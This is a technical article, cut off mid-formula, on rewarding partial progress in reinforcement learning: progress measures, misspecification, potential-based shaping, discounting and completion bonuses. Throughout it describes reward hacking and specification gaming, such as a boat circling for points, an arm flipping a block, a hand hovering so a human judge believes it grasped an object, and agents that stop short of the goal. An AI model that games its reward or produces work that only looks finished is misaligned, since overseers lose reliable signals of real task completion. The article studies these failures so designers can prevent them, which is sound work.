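# Proxy rewards that pay for partial progress instead of task completion

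## Why designers reward progress, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The learner, or *agent*, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and its *return* is the total reward the agent receives during that attempt. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the average return.

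Many set-ups give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps into the episode by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Reward differs from *value*, which is the reward the agent can still expect from a state onwards. A runner one metre short of a prize is in a high-value state, even if that state itself gives no reward.

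Suppose an agent is trained on a 100-metre course, and the designer's *true objective* is for it to cross the finish line. *Completion* is a yes-or-no fact about an episode, namely whether the agent crossed the line. But the designer gives the agent one point per metre. These points are a *proxy reward*, a reward that a computer can calculate and that stands in for the true objective during training. More narrowly, they are a *progress proxy*, because they reward advancing towards the end of the task. Nobody wants metres for their own sake, so the choice needs explaining.

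### Why completion alone teaches so little

Suppose a course requires twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row, and any wrong choice ends the episode. An untrained agent that picks at random has a 2^-20 chance of finishing, or about one in a million. Over 100,000 episodes, it has about a 9% chance of finishing at least once. If only finishing earns a reward, every other episode returns zero, so the agent can't learn from those episodes which choices were better.

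The problem is that the returns are all the same, whatever their value. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), which uses a chain task of this sort, proposes measuring how hard a task is to explore by how much returns vary under a random policy. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they barely vary. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must get up a hill and loses a point per time step, a random policy returns −200 every time because the episode stops at 200 steps.

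Large amounts of computing don't necessarily help. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object and put it on one of four shelves. It was rewarded only when it had done both. A standard learning algorithm trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward. Language models can have the same problem. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward in a pass-or-fail training run stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and shifts the model towards the better ones. When every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so the model doesn't change.

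Rewarding each metre of progress breaks the tie between episodes that fall short of the finish. An episode that ends at seven metres now scores higher than one that ends at four, so the agent can improve long before it first reaches the finish. Designers of drone-racing agents do this routinely. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) rewards progress towards the next gate because this "reduces sparsity", and *SkyDreamer* (2025) does so to speed up training. Rewarding progress is also tempting in driving, because much of what makes a drive good or bad, such as whether the car arrived, is known only at the end. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and were confident that 13 of them used *reward shaping*, which means adding reward for behaviour that the designer expects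 to help along the way.

Rewarding progress does not always help an agent start learning, however. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a named tip. The model never solved the puzzle by chance. One method they tried rewards each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success, which is estimated by completing the attempt several times from before and after the step. Since none of these completions succeeded, the estimated change was always zero. When stronger models did the estimating, they produced a signal at half or more of the steps, but the small model still failed, often filling its answers with repeated characters. Training succeeded when the researchers mixed in easier graphs, with five branches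 of five nodes each, and rewarded only correct answers.

Metres don't have that defect, because they can be counted whether or not anyone finishes. The share of tests that a program passes doesn't have it either. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used that share as the reward to train a language model on programming problems it had never fully solved. After this warm-up, the model still passed all the tests in less than 1% of attempts, but that was enough to continue training with reward only for full passes. The share of problems it could solve within a fixed number of attempts then rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

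Rewarding progress is sometimes unnecessary. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target. One version of the reward increased as the arm got closer. Another subtracted a point per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped moving. The arm learned faster when rewarded for closeness, but training with the flat penalty produced better final behaviour. Arms trained that way reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. This method requires the untrained agent to reach the goal by chance now and then, and their rule of thumb is ten times in 20,000 steps. If the agent can do that, rewarding completion alone is at least worth trying.

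### Four ways to score without finishing

The most blatant way to exploit a progress reward is to go in circles. If the counter adds points for forward movement and subtracts none for going back, a ten-metre loop run thirty times earns 300 points, while a clean finish earns 100. Knox and colleagues draw such a loop as an example of a common loophole. The best-known real case is a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020).

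An agent may also stop before a risky last stretch. Suppose there is a ditch at the 90-metre mark, which the agent clears with probability 0.6, and the designer deducts 20 points for a fall. Going on gains ten points if the agent clears the ditch and loses twenty if it falls, for an average of −2. Stopping at 90 metres is therefore the better policy, but an agent that follows it never finishes. Without the penalty, going on would be worth +6 on average, so the reward for distance causes harm here only in combination with a sensible-looking penalty for falls.

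Stopping partway becomes even more attractive if the agent is rewarded for every step it spends there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary state with no reward, a halfway state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward, M, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state for a long time. The halfway state has high value because it leads to the goal. A designer who therefore gives it a small reward, say M/20, has confused value with reward. The agent can now collect M/20 at every step by staying halfway, but can collect M only rarely. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, staying halfway forever maximises the proxy reward, even though it is the worst possible policy under the true objective.

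Rewarding partial progress can also favour a route that goes far but rarely reaches the end. Suppose an agent scores one point per metre on a 100-metre course that forks. On the left path it always reaches a wall at 90 metres and climbs over it to finish one time in twenty. On the right path it falls at 10 metres four times in ten and otherwise finishes. The left path averages 90.5 points and the right path 64, even though the agent finishes 5% of the time on the left and 60% on the right. This problem is harder to notice by watching, because the agent on the left is plainly trying to finish every time. Scores for partial progress can also differ widely from completion rates in practice. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim, the best agent earned 54.8% of the partial credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

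Last, the agent can produce a *near miss*, something that only looks nearly done. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. They also describe a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, which made the person judging the video think the hand had grasped it. The hand's reward came from a *reward model*, a trained network that outputs reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually fit such a network to human comparisons. People pick the better of two attempts, and the network learns scores that predict their picks.

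A model can fall just short of completing a task without gaming its reward. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent language models on simulated banking work. The models reached the right main decision in 574 single-turn attempts, but in 173 of those they failed to carry out everything the decision required. A reward based only on the decision would have been the same for all 574.

### What misspecification means

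All four failures fit one definition. Write J(π) for how well a policy π does by the true objective (on the course, its probability of finishing) and Ĵ(π) for its average return under the proxy. The proxy is *misspecified* if there are two policies A and B such that

J(A) > J(B) but Ĵ(A) < Ĵ(B).

That is, the true objective ranks A above B and the proxy ranks B above A. With the right path as A and the left path as B, the numbers are 0.60 > 0.05 and 64 < 90.5. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards "hackable" when such a reversal exists. Wang and colleagues put it a little more broadly: misspecification occurs whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's ordering, which on the face of it would include ties. *Reward hacking* is what happens when an agent makes use of the gap, raising the proxy in a way that fails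 or harms the true objective. (The term is slightly unfair, as Knox and colleagues point out, since the agent is correctly optimising what somebody else got wrong.)

The definition compares whole policies, so a proxy can reward odd-looking steps or omit parts of the task without ranking a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, some choices of rooms tie, but none are ranked in the wrong order. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outranks one that cleans both other rooms.

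That example allows only a handful of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every possible mixture of actions is allowed, a reversal always exists unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. So practically every proxy worth using is misspecified somewhere, and that alone is no reason to fault its designer. It matters more how bad the reversal is and whether training is likely to lead to it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats agreement with human rankings as a matter of degree. Some reversals are bad enough to detect before any training. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, and seven of the nine published driving rewards they could score ranked the crash higher.

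An agent can also fail because it has learned badly, even when the proxy ranks policies correctly. Suppose an agent stalls at 40 metres on a course without forks, ditches or penalties, earning 40 points when a finish would earn 100. The proxy ranks these two policies as the designer would, but the agent hasn't found the better one. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, 2019) notes that simple rewards for distance to the goal often fail because learning gets stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse though some large change would make it better. For example, an agent with a wall between itself and the goal may have to walk away from the goal to get round the wall, losing points on the way.

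The distinction matters because more training or a better algorithm may free the agent stuck at 40 metres, but can make matters worse when the reward is misspecified. As Krakovna and colleagues observe, a very good algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

Real cases can involve both faults. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes driving agents that waited at green lights because they were rewarded for standing still at red, and the next red always came soon. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, which suggests that driving on had yielded more reward all along. But the finished agents still slowed down before green lights, presumably to catch the red. Telling the two faults apart requires at least a comparison of returns, which published work often omits. Of eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and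 colleagues examined closely, only three reported the return.

A designer who rewards partial progress has several questions to settle, roughly in this order. How should progress be measured so that the agent earns nothing by going in circles? How large must the reward for finishing be before the agent will attempt a difficult last step? Should speed, comfort and safety have their own reward terms, or is a single progress term with firm rules better? If a trained agent stops short of the goal, is the fault in the reward or the learning algorithm? For language-model agents, whose progress is measured by sub-goals and tests, how much reward should partial credit earn? Where human comparisons supply the reward, do they train the reward model to favour work that looks nearly finished, and how could a designer detect and fix that?

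## Choosing a measure of progress

Different ways of counting metres of progress give very different totals when a course bends or an agent turns round, stalls or takes a detour. Even designers working on the same problem measure progress differently. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no standard definition of progress in rewards for self-driving cars. Some designers rewarded distance travelled, and others rewarded speed, acceleration, nearness to the destination or overtaking.

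### What the common measures reward

In the formulas below, p_t is the agent's position after t steps, |p − q| is the straight-line distance between two points, and r_t is the reward for the step from t to t + 1. The episode ends after N steps.

The crudest measure is *path length*, the ground the agent covers in any direction:

r_t = |p_{t+1} − p_t|

Rewarding speed is equivalent to rewarding distance travelled, because speed added up over time is distance. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that an agent can collect such rewards while moving away from its goal.

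*Net displacement* is the straight-line distance from the start. The agent gains points as that distance grows and loses them as it shrinks:

r_t = |p_{t+1} − p_0| − |p_t − p_0|

This suits a task like "get as far from here as you can". If there is a particular finish, it makes more sense to reward the *fall in distance to the goal*. With d_t for the distance that remains after t steps,

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

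Straight-line distances are risky, though. Suppose the 100-metre course is a horseshoe with a fence down the middle. It runs 45 metres out, 10 across and 45 back, so the finish is only 10 metres from the start. An agent rewarded for net displacement does best to stop at the far end, where it has about 46 points, because finishing would leave it with 10. An agent rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the finish loses about 36 points on the way out before it gains any.

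*Progress along the route* avoids this. If ℓ_t is the length of route that lies behind the agent, then

r_t = ℓ_{t+1} − ℓ_t

and every metre of the horseshoe counts the same. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer this measure for driving, since roads seldom run straight to the destination, and the CaRL driving agents train on a version of it.

The drawback of rewarding progress is that designers need a way to measure the distance to the goal. *GRIDTOPIX* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in simulated buildings, designers usually reward an agent walking to a given point for reducing its remaining distance, measured along the shortest walkable path. For two agents carrying furniture together, they use Manhattan distance, which adds the distances along the two axes of a grid and ignores obstacles. In some tasks, checking whether the agent has arrived is easy, but no known method quickly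 computes its distance to the goal. Measuring distance can still be worthwhile. When Jain and colleagues dropped the progress term and rewarded only completion, the furniture carriers' success rate fell from 58% to 1%.

A designer who doesn't want to punish backtracking can reward the *furthest point reached so far*. If m_t is the largest value of ℓ up to step t, then

r_t = m_{t+1} − m_t

and the agent earns points only when it beats its own record. Another option is to measure *final distance only*: the agent receives d_0 − d_N at the end of the episode and nothing before. Or the designer can set up *checkpoints*, each worth a fixed reward the first time the agent passes it. One of the driving rewards in Abouelazm and colleagues' review works like this, with checkpoints at 40% and 60% of the way.

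Progress can be measured as a share of the task instead of a distance in metres. *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2019) scores this share between 0 and 1. For a robot that stacks blocks, it is the height of the stack divided by the target height.

A designer can also reward *nearness at every step*, perhaps by accident:

r_t = 100 − d_{t+1}

A reward for nearness depends on how close the agent is to the goal, whereas a reward for the fall in distance depends on how much closer it has moved. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes this comparison for a walking robot, between rewarding the current level of a score and rewarding improvement in it. An agent that stands still keeps receiving the reward for the current level but gets nothing for improvement.

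The table shows all eight measures applied to five episodes on a straight 100-metre course. The agent moves one metre per step, and rewards are not discounted. The circling agent runs five metres out and five back, forever. The out-and-back agent runs to the 50-metre mark and returns to the start. In the detour episode, the agent runs to the 60-metre mark, goes back to the 40-metre mark to get round an obstacle, and then finishes. There is a checkpoint every 25 metres, worth 25 points.

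| Measure | Finish | Stop at 90 m | Circle forever | Out and back | Detour, then finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 100 | 90 | 10 per lap, no limit | 100 | 140 |
| Nearness at every step | 5,050 | 4,095, then 90 per step | 25 per lap, no limit | 2,500 | 7,050 |
| Net displacement | 100 | 90 | 0 after each lap | 0 | 100 |
| Fall in distance to the goal | 100 | 90 | 0 after each lap | 0 | 100 |
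| Progress along the route | 100 | 90 | 0 after each lap | 0 | 100 |
| Furthest point so far | 100 | 90 | 5, once | 50 | 100 |
| Final distance only | 100 | 90 | 0 to 5, if time runs out | 0 | 100 |
| Checkpoints | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Rewarding path length gives the out-and-back agent as much reward as the finisher, and gives more to an agent that takes a longer route. Rewarding nearness to the goal at every step is worse, because an agent standing at the 90-metre mark has a higher total reward than the finisher after eleven steps. Net displacement, distance to the goal and distance along the route give the same result here only because the course is straight.

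In the column for stopping at 90 metres, six of the eight measures give the agent exactly 90% of what a finisher earns, and checkpoints give it 75%. A good measure of progress stops the agent from gaining reward by going in circles, but it does much less to stop the agent from giving up near the end.

### Why circling can earn exactly nothing

The measures that give the circling agent nothing have a common form. Each takes a score Φ that depends only on the agent's current state, such as minus the distance to the goal, and rewards the change in that score. Over an episode, the rewards add up to

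[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel and the sum *telescopes*. The total depends only on the first and last states. In a loop these are the same state, so a loop of any length earns zero. For the same reason, rewarding only the final distance gives the same total as rewarding each fall in distance. The two differ in when the agent gets the points, which strongly affects learning.

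Path length can't be expressed as the change in a state score. Each step adds a positive amount or zero, so a loop that covers any distance has a positive total, while the change in a state score over a loop is always zero. Conversely, if every loop totals zero and the agent can get from any state to any other, all paths from the start to a given state have the same total reward, which can serve as that state's score. A designer can therefore check a progress reward by looking for a loop with a positive total.

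Another option is to reward each increase in m, the furthest point the agent has reached so far. This measure depends on where the agent has been as well as where it is. If the state includes m, the rewards telescope to m_N − m_0, so the agent can't earn more than the length of the course, however much it circles. But it keeps its points if it walks back to the start.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) ran into a positive loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Some retellings say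 it circled the goal instead. If the reward had been one point per metre of approach, each lap would have earned 40 to 100 points, since half of every circle brings the rider nearer to the goal. With the goal a kilometre away, 10 to 25 laps would have earned as much as reaching it.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states in which an agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back. It can then move back and forth between two states indefinitely, gaining 1 point per round trip. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, the same as with no bonus.

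Another old example is a soccer-playing agent that gets a reward for touching the ball. People often describe it as something that happened, and usually trace it to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell's 1999 paper on reward shaping. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says only that such an agent might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. It would earn a point each time it made contact and lose nothing when it broke contact.

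More recent soccer robots still get a very small reward for going after the ball. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05 and scoring a goal a weight of 1,000. If speed is in metres per second, a robot running at the ball at one metre per second would need 20,000 steps to get as much reward as it would from one goal. A robot could still collect reward by approaching the ball over and over, but in practice it would get more by scoring.

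CoastRunners, the boat-racing game from the first section, doesn't directly reward progress round the course, though it is often cited as a warning against doing so. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

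Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as shaping that changed the best policy because it isn't the change in a state score. The arithmetic is the same even if one objects that nobody added shaping to a reward for winning the race, since the game's score was the agent's only reward. The agent earns points for hitting a target and loses none when the target reappears, so each lap of the lagoon earns points overall. If the agent had instead been rewarded for its change in distance along the route, a full lap would have earned it nothing. The same would be true if the targets never reappeared, once the agent had knocked them over.

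Designers can also prevent reward loops without subtracting points. Hundt and colleagues give their robot no reward when it knocks over its own stack, and they reset the scene when progress falls so that it can't continue from the toppled stack. Without the reset, their reward would resemble the bicycle reward, because the robot could topple the stack and earn reward for rebuilding it. In simulation, their full method raised the share of successful attempts at stacking four cubes from 13% to 100%, and they credit the largest part of their improvement to this treatment of reversals.

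### Adding progress without changing the best policy

Suppose a task already has a reward R that the designer trusts, such as 100 points for finishing. The designer wants to add a second reward, F, to help the agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that F is safe if it has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any fixed score of states, which they call a *potential*. The best policies under R + F are then exactly the best policies under R. This is *potential-based shaping*. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires, as Klassen notes, that every policy eventually reaches a final state after which there is no more reward.

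The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. By definition, Q satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E means the average over the states s′ that might follow, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

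Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q, so Q − Φ gives the expected returns under the new reward. In any state, the shaping lowers the expected return of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

The same argument applies to any fixed policy. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. By the earlier definition, potential-based shaping can't make a well-specified reward misspecified.

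The shaping can help or hinder learning, but it doesn't change what the agent is ultimately trying to do. *Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2003 proof that, for an agent that stores a separate value estimate for each state, adding the shaping is equivalent to starting those estimates at Φ instead of zero. The designer is giving the agent a first guess about which states are good, and a poor guess may waste a lot of training time.

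The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, because then the agent would have nothing left to work out. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell approximated it on a grid where each step costs one point and the agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time (otherwise in a random one). A trip of k squares should take about k/0.8 steps, so they set Φ to minus that number. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. There they used

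Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of sub-goals reached and t is an estimate of how many steps the trip takes. The fraction is roughly the share of the task still to do, and the 0.5 presumably assumes that the agent is halfway to its next sub-goal. The same recipe would work for any task made up of ordered stages, and a designer can also fit Φ to data instead of writing it by hand.

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) examines when the theorem applies and summarises the 1999 result as showing that this form is both sufficient and necessary. "Necessary" here means that adding any other F changes the best policy in at least one task, so other changes may still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that leave a given task's best policies unchanged.

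### What discounting does to plain differences

Designers often leave out the γ in the formula because the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), looks like the natural way to reward progress. For example, Jain and colleagues describe rewarding the plain change in distance to the goal, but they train their agents to maximise a discounted return.

With γ below 1, the plain differences no longer cancel. A gain of one point now and a loss of one point later leave a small profit, because the later loss counts for less. Collecting the terms for an agent that carries on indefinitely gives

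Σ γ^t [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + γ²Φ(s_3) + …]

The first term is minus the starting score, which the agent can't change. The second is a weighted average of all later scores, with more weight on earlier ones. So, under discounting, rewarding plain changes in nearness is the same as rewarding nearness at every step, apart from a constant and a factor of 1 − γ. If the episode ends, the formula still holds if we count the final score as if the agent stayed there forever.

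The damage is slight for circling. With γ = 0.99, an agent that runs five metres out and five back forever collects 2.5 points in total, compared with 63.4 for one that runs straight to the finish. The 2.5 points are the circling agent's average nearness, weighted almost evenly.

A detour can make stopping partway the better policy. Suppose a wall blocks the course at 50 metres, and the only way round it starts 40 metres behind the starting line. An agent that runs up to the wall and stays there gets 50 points before discounting and 39.5 after. An agent that goes back 40 metres and then runs 140 metres to the finish gets 100 points before discounting but only 17.4 after, because its losses come first. Adding 100 points for finishing doesn't change which policy is better. The agent receives those points on the 180th step, when they are worth 16.5, so its total rises only to 33.9.

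With the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), shaping adds nothing to either agent's total in the long run, provided the designer also handles the finish as the next part describes. The agent that finishes gets 16.5 and the one at the wall gets 0.

With the correct formula, an agent can also lose points while standing still, which surprises people who watch the rewards step by step. If its score is its distance from the start and it stops at 90 metres, it receives (0.99 − 1) × 90 = −0.9 points per step. Discounted and added up from the moment it stops, these rewards come to −90, which gradually cancels all the credit the agent received for getting there.

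When the route to the goal is direct, favouring early gains only encourages speed, which a designer may want. But Grześ warns that plain differences in progress are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Whether they do depends on the task.

### Taking back credit at the end of an episode

Stopping at 90 metres works out differently if the episode ends there, because the agent has no further steps on which to pay anything back. Grześ works out what the shaping adds in that case. For an episode of N steps whose return would otherwise be U, the return with shaping is

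U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting score is the same whatever the agent does, but the final score, Φ(s_N), depends on where the agent ends up, so it can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a score of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a score of 10. The start has a score of 0. The agent should choose the ending with the reward of 100. With shaping, however, that ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the other is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The same problem occurs in games between several agents. In a two-player game with endings worth +10, +9 and −10, a large enough score on the −10 ending makes it a stable outcome that both players will stick to.

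The remedy is to set the score to zero whenever an episode ends, whether the agent has finished, crashed or run out of time. The 90-metre mark then scores 90 for an agent that passes through it and 0 for one whose time runs out there. On the last step of an episode, F is therefore −Φ(s), where s is the state before that step. Setting F itself to zero on the last step, as Grześ once proposed, isn't enough, because it leaves the agent with the score of the state just before the end.

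On the 100-metre course, this rule cancels all partial credit. An agent that quits at 90 metres loses its 90 points when it quits. An agent that finishes also loses its distance points and keeps only the completion reward. At the fork from the first section, the right path is now the better choice. It earns 60% of the completion reward on average, while the left path, which nearly always ended at 90 metres, earns 5%. But if there is no separate completion reward, every policy earns the same total and the agent has nothing to learn.

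If a designer uses minus the remaining distance as the score, the score is −10 at the 90-metre mark, so an agent that quits there receives 10 points for quitting, and one that quits at 10 metres receives 90. Without discounting (γ = 1), every episode gains 100 points from the shaping, wherever it ends, so the ranking of policies still depends only on the original reward. Any constant works as the final score in this case, as long as every ending has the same one. The signal may still confuse an agent that has only learned the last few steps.

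Most practical progress rewards leave this rule out. The shaped reward that Jain and colleagues describe adds a completion reward, a progress term and small penalties, such as one for each step, but has no term that takes progress back if the agent fails. One good reason to leave the rule out is that if the designer takes back all partial credit, all unfinished episodes from the same start gain the same total from shaping, wherever they end. An algorithm that updates its value estimates step by step can still learn from the order in which the rewards arrive, but one that only compares the total returns of whole attempts can't use the shaping to tell these episodes apart.

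Sometimes the designer prefers an agent that gets to 90 metres to one that gets to 10. Distance is then part of the true objective, and it is right to let the agent keep the credit for it. But the guarantee from the 1999 theorem no longer applies, and an agent may score higher by stopping and keeping its points than by trying to finish.

### Distance rewards in Sonic the Hedgehog

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) combines several of these choices in one benchmark. It uses 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games to test how well agents apply what they have learned to new levels. In most levels, the player runs mainly from left to right. The agent earns points in proportion to its horizontal distance from the start, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000, and loses points for moving left. Finishing also earns a bonus, which falls steadily from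 1,000 for an instant finish to zero at 4,500 time steps, or about five minutes, when the episode ends.

The distance points telescope, so running back and forth earns nothing before discounting. But the reward includes no deduction at the end of an episode. Losing a life ends the episode, so an agent that dies halfway through a level keeps its 4,500 points.

Horizontal distance also differs from distance along the route. In the second act of Labyrinth Zone, the player runs right, has to go left for a long stretch, and then has to run right again to get back to the earlier total. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through this, which is 300 to 450 time steps. One of the learning algorithms, PPO, used a discount factor of 0.99, so points on the far side of the detour would be discounted to between 1% and 5% of their value when the agent has to decide to turn back. (Nichol and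 colleagues note that discounting may also make the finishing bonus useless to agents.) A measure that followed the route would have rewarded the agent for going left, but somebody would have had to trace the route through every level. Nichol and colleagues left out some levels that were incompatible even with the simpler measure.

They instead trained their agents on the furthest point reached so far in the episode, while still scoring them on the original reward. An agent could now go left during training without losing reward. This gave a "sizable performance boost" to Rainbow, another of their learning algorithms. But the change only removed the penalty for turning back and, as they acknowledge, the altered reward contains no information about when or how to do so.

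The results are consistent with that. Agents trained on the whole training set with PPO and Rainbow scored 9,871 and 9,273 points, respectively, on the first act of Emerald Hill Zone, but 1,338 and 1,421 on the second act of Labyrinth Zone, which was also in the training set.

On the first act of Hydrocity Zone, one of the test levels, Rainbow finished training with an average of 867.2 points and no variation between runs. When Nichol and colleagues trained it on other levels first, it again finished with exactly 867.2. Presumably every run ended at the same obstacle, less than a tenth of the way through. A script that never looked at the screen reached 3,896 on that level. It ran right and jumped at random, went left for a while whenever running right had stopped earning points, and repeated whatever had worked best. The script had a built-in rule for turning back, which agents couldn't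 learn from the reward.

Over all eleven test levels, people averaged 7,438 points. The best learning agent averaged 3,128, and PPO without prior training averaged 1,489, below the script's 1,904. As with the forked course, these averages make it hard to tell how often an agent finished.

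## Making completion worth more than stopping short

Most of the progress measures in the last section give an agent that stops at 90 metres nine tenths of the reward for finishing. The usual remedy is a completion bonus. The bonus needed depends on the agent's alternatives and on how much reward it would lose if an attempt failed.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose policy A always reaches the 90-metre mark and never finishes, while policy B finishes 80% of the time and otherwise falls at 30 metres. At one point per metre, A averages 90 points and B averages

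0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86

so the proxy ranks A higher, although A never completes the task. A bonus of b points for finishing adds 0.8b to B's average and nothing to A's. B comes out ahead when 86 + 0.8b > 90, which means that b must be more than 5.

For any two policies, let D_A and D_B be the average points for distance and p_A and p_B the chances of finishing, with p_B the larger. B ranks higher if

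b > (D_A − D_B) / (p_B − p_A)

At the fork in the first section, an agent that takes the left path averages 90.5 points and finishes 5% of the time, while one that takes the right path averages 64 points and finishes 60% of the time. For the right path to earn more on average, the completion bonus must exceed 26.5/0.55, or about 48 points. If a designer chose a 10-point bonus after looking only at A and B, the agent would still take the left path.

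No completion bonus is large enough to rank every pair of policies by completion rate. Suppose policy A finishes 10% of the time and otherwise stops just short of the line, while policy B finishes 11% of the time and otherwise falls at the start. A averages almost 100 points for distance and B averages 11, so the bonus must exceed about 8,900 points for B to score higher. As the gap between two completion rates shrinks, the required bonus can grow without limit. But few designers would insist on B here. A more practical approach is to decide how large a difference in completion rate matters, then check the bonus against the policies that training might plausibly produce.

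Knox and colleagues give an example in which rewarding distance alone produces an exact tie. One ride service always drops its passengers halfway. Another takes half of them all the way and cancels the other trips before they start. Both cover half the distance on average, but the researchers would rather use the second for their own commutes. Any positive bonus for completing the trip breaks the tie. It doesn't address their further point that passengers are probably worst off when they are far from both ends of the route. If so, a drive that ends in the middle should score below one that never starts, and a fixed reward per metre can't produce that ranking.

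*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when an agent's reward was just its measured progress, its success rate rose at first and then fell during training, while its reward per episode increased. The agent drifted towards attempts that earned a high reward but still failed.

Long tasks raise the same problem at every stage. *FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a pair of AirPods into their case, an eight-stage job. The robot is rewarded for the change in its estimated progress. It also gets a fixed bonus whenever a trained network detects that it has reached a later stage, and a final reward for the whole job. Without the stage bonus, a robot near the end of a stage would have little left to gain by finishing it. But the robot keeps the bonus if it slips back to an earlier stage, so in principle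 it could pull an earbud out, put it in again and collect the bonus twice, like the bicycle rider going in circles.

Rewards for an early stage of a task can also keep an agent at that stage. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise reward code for simulated robots. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket.

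### A risky last stretch

Now put an agent at the 90-metre mark, with 90 points already earned. If it stops, it keeps them. If it goes on, it crashes with probability 0.3, which costs 50 points, and otherwise gains the last ten metres and the bonus. Going on is the better choice if

0.7(10 + b) − 0.3 × 50 > 0

so b must be more than about 11.4. With q for the chance of a crash, c for the penalty and m for the distance points still to come, the condition is

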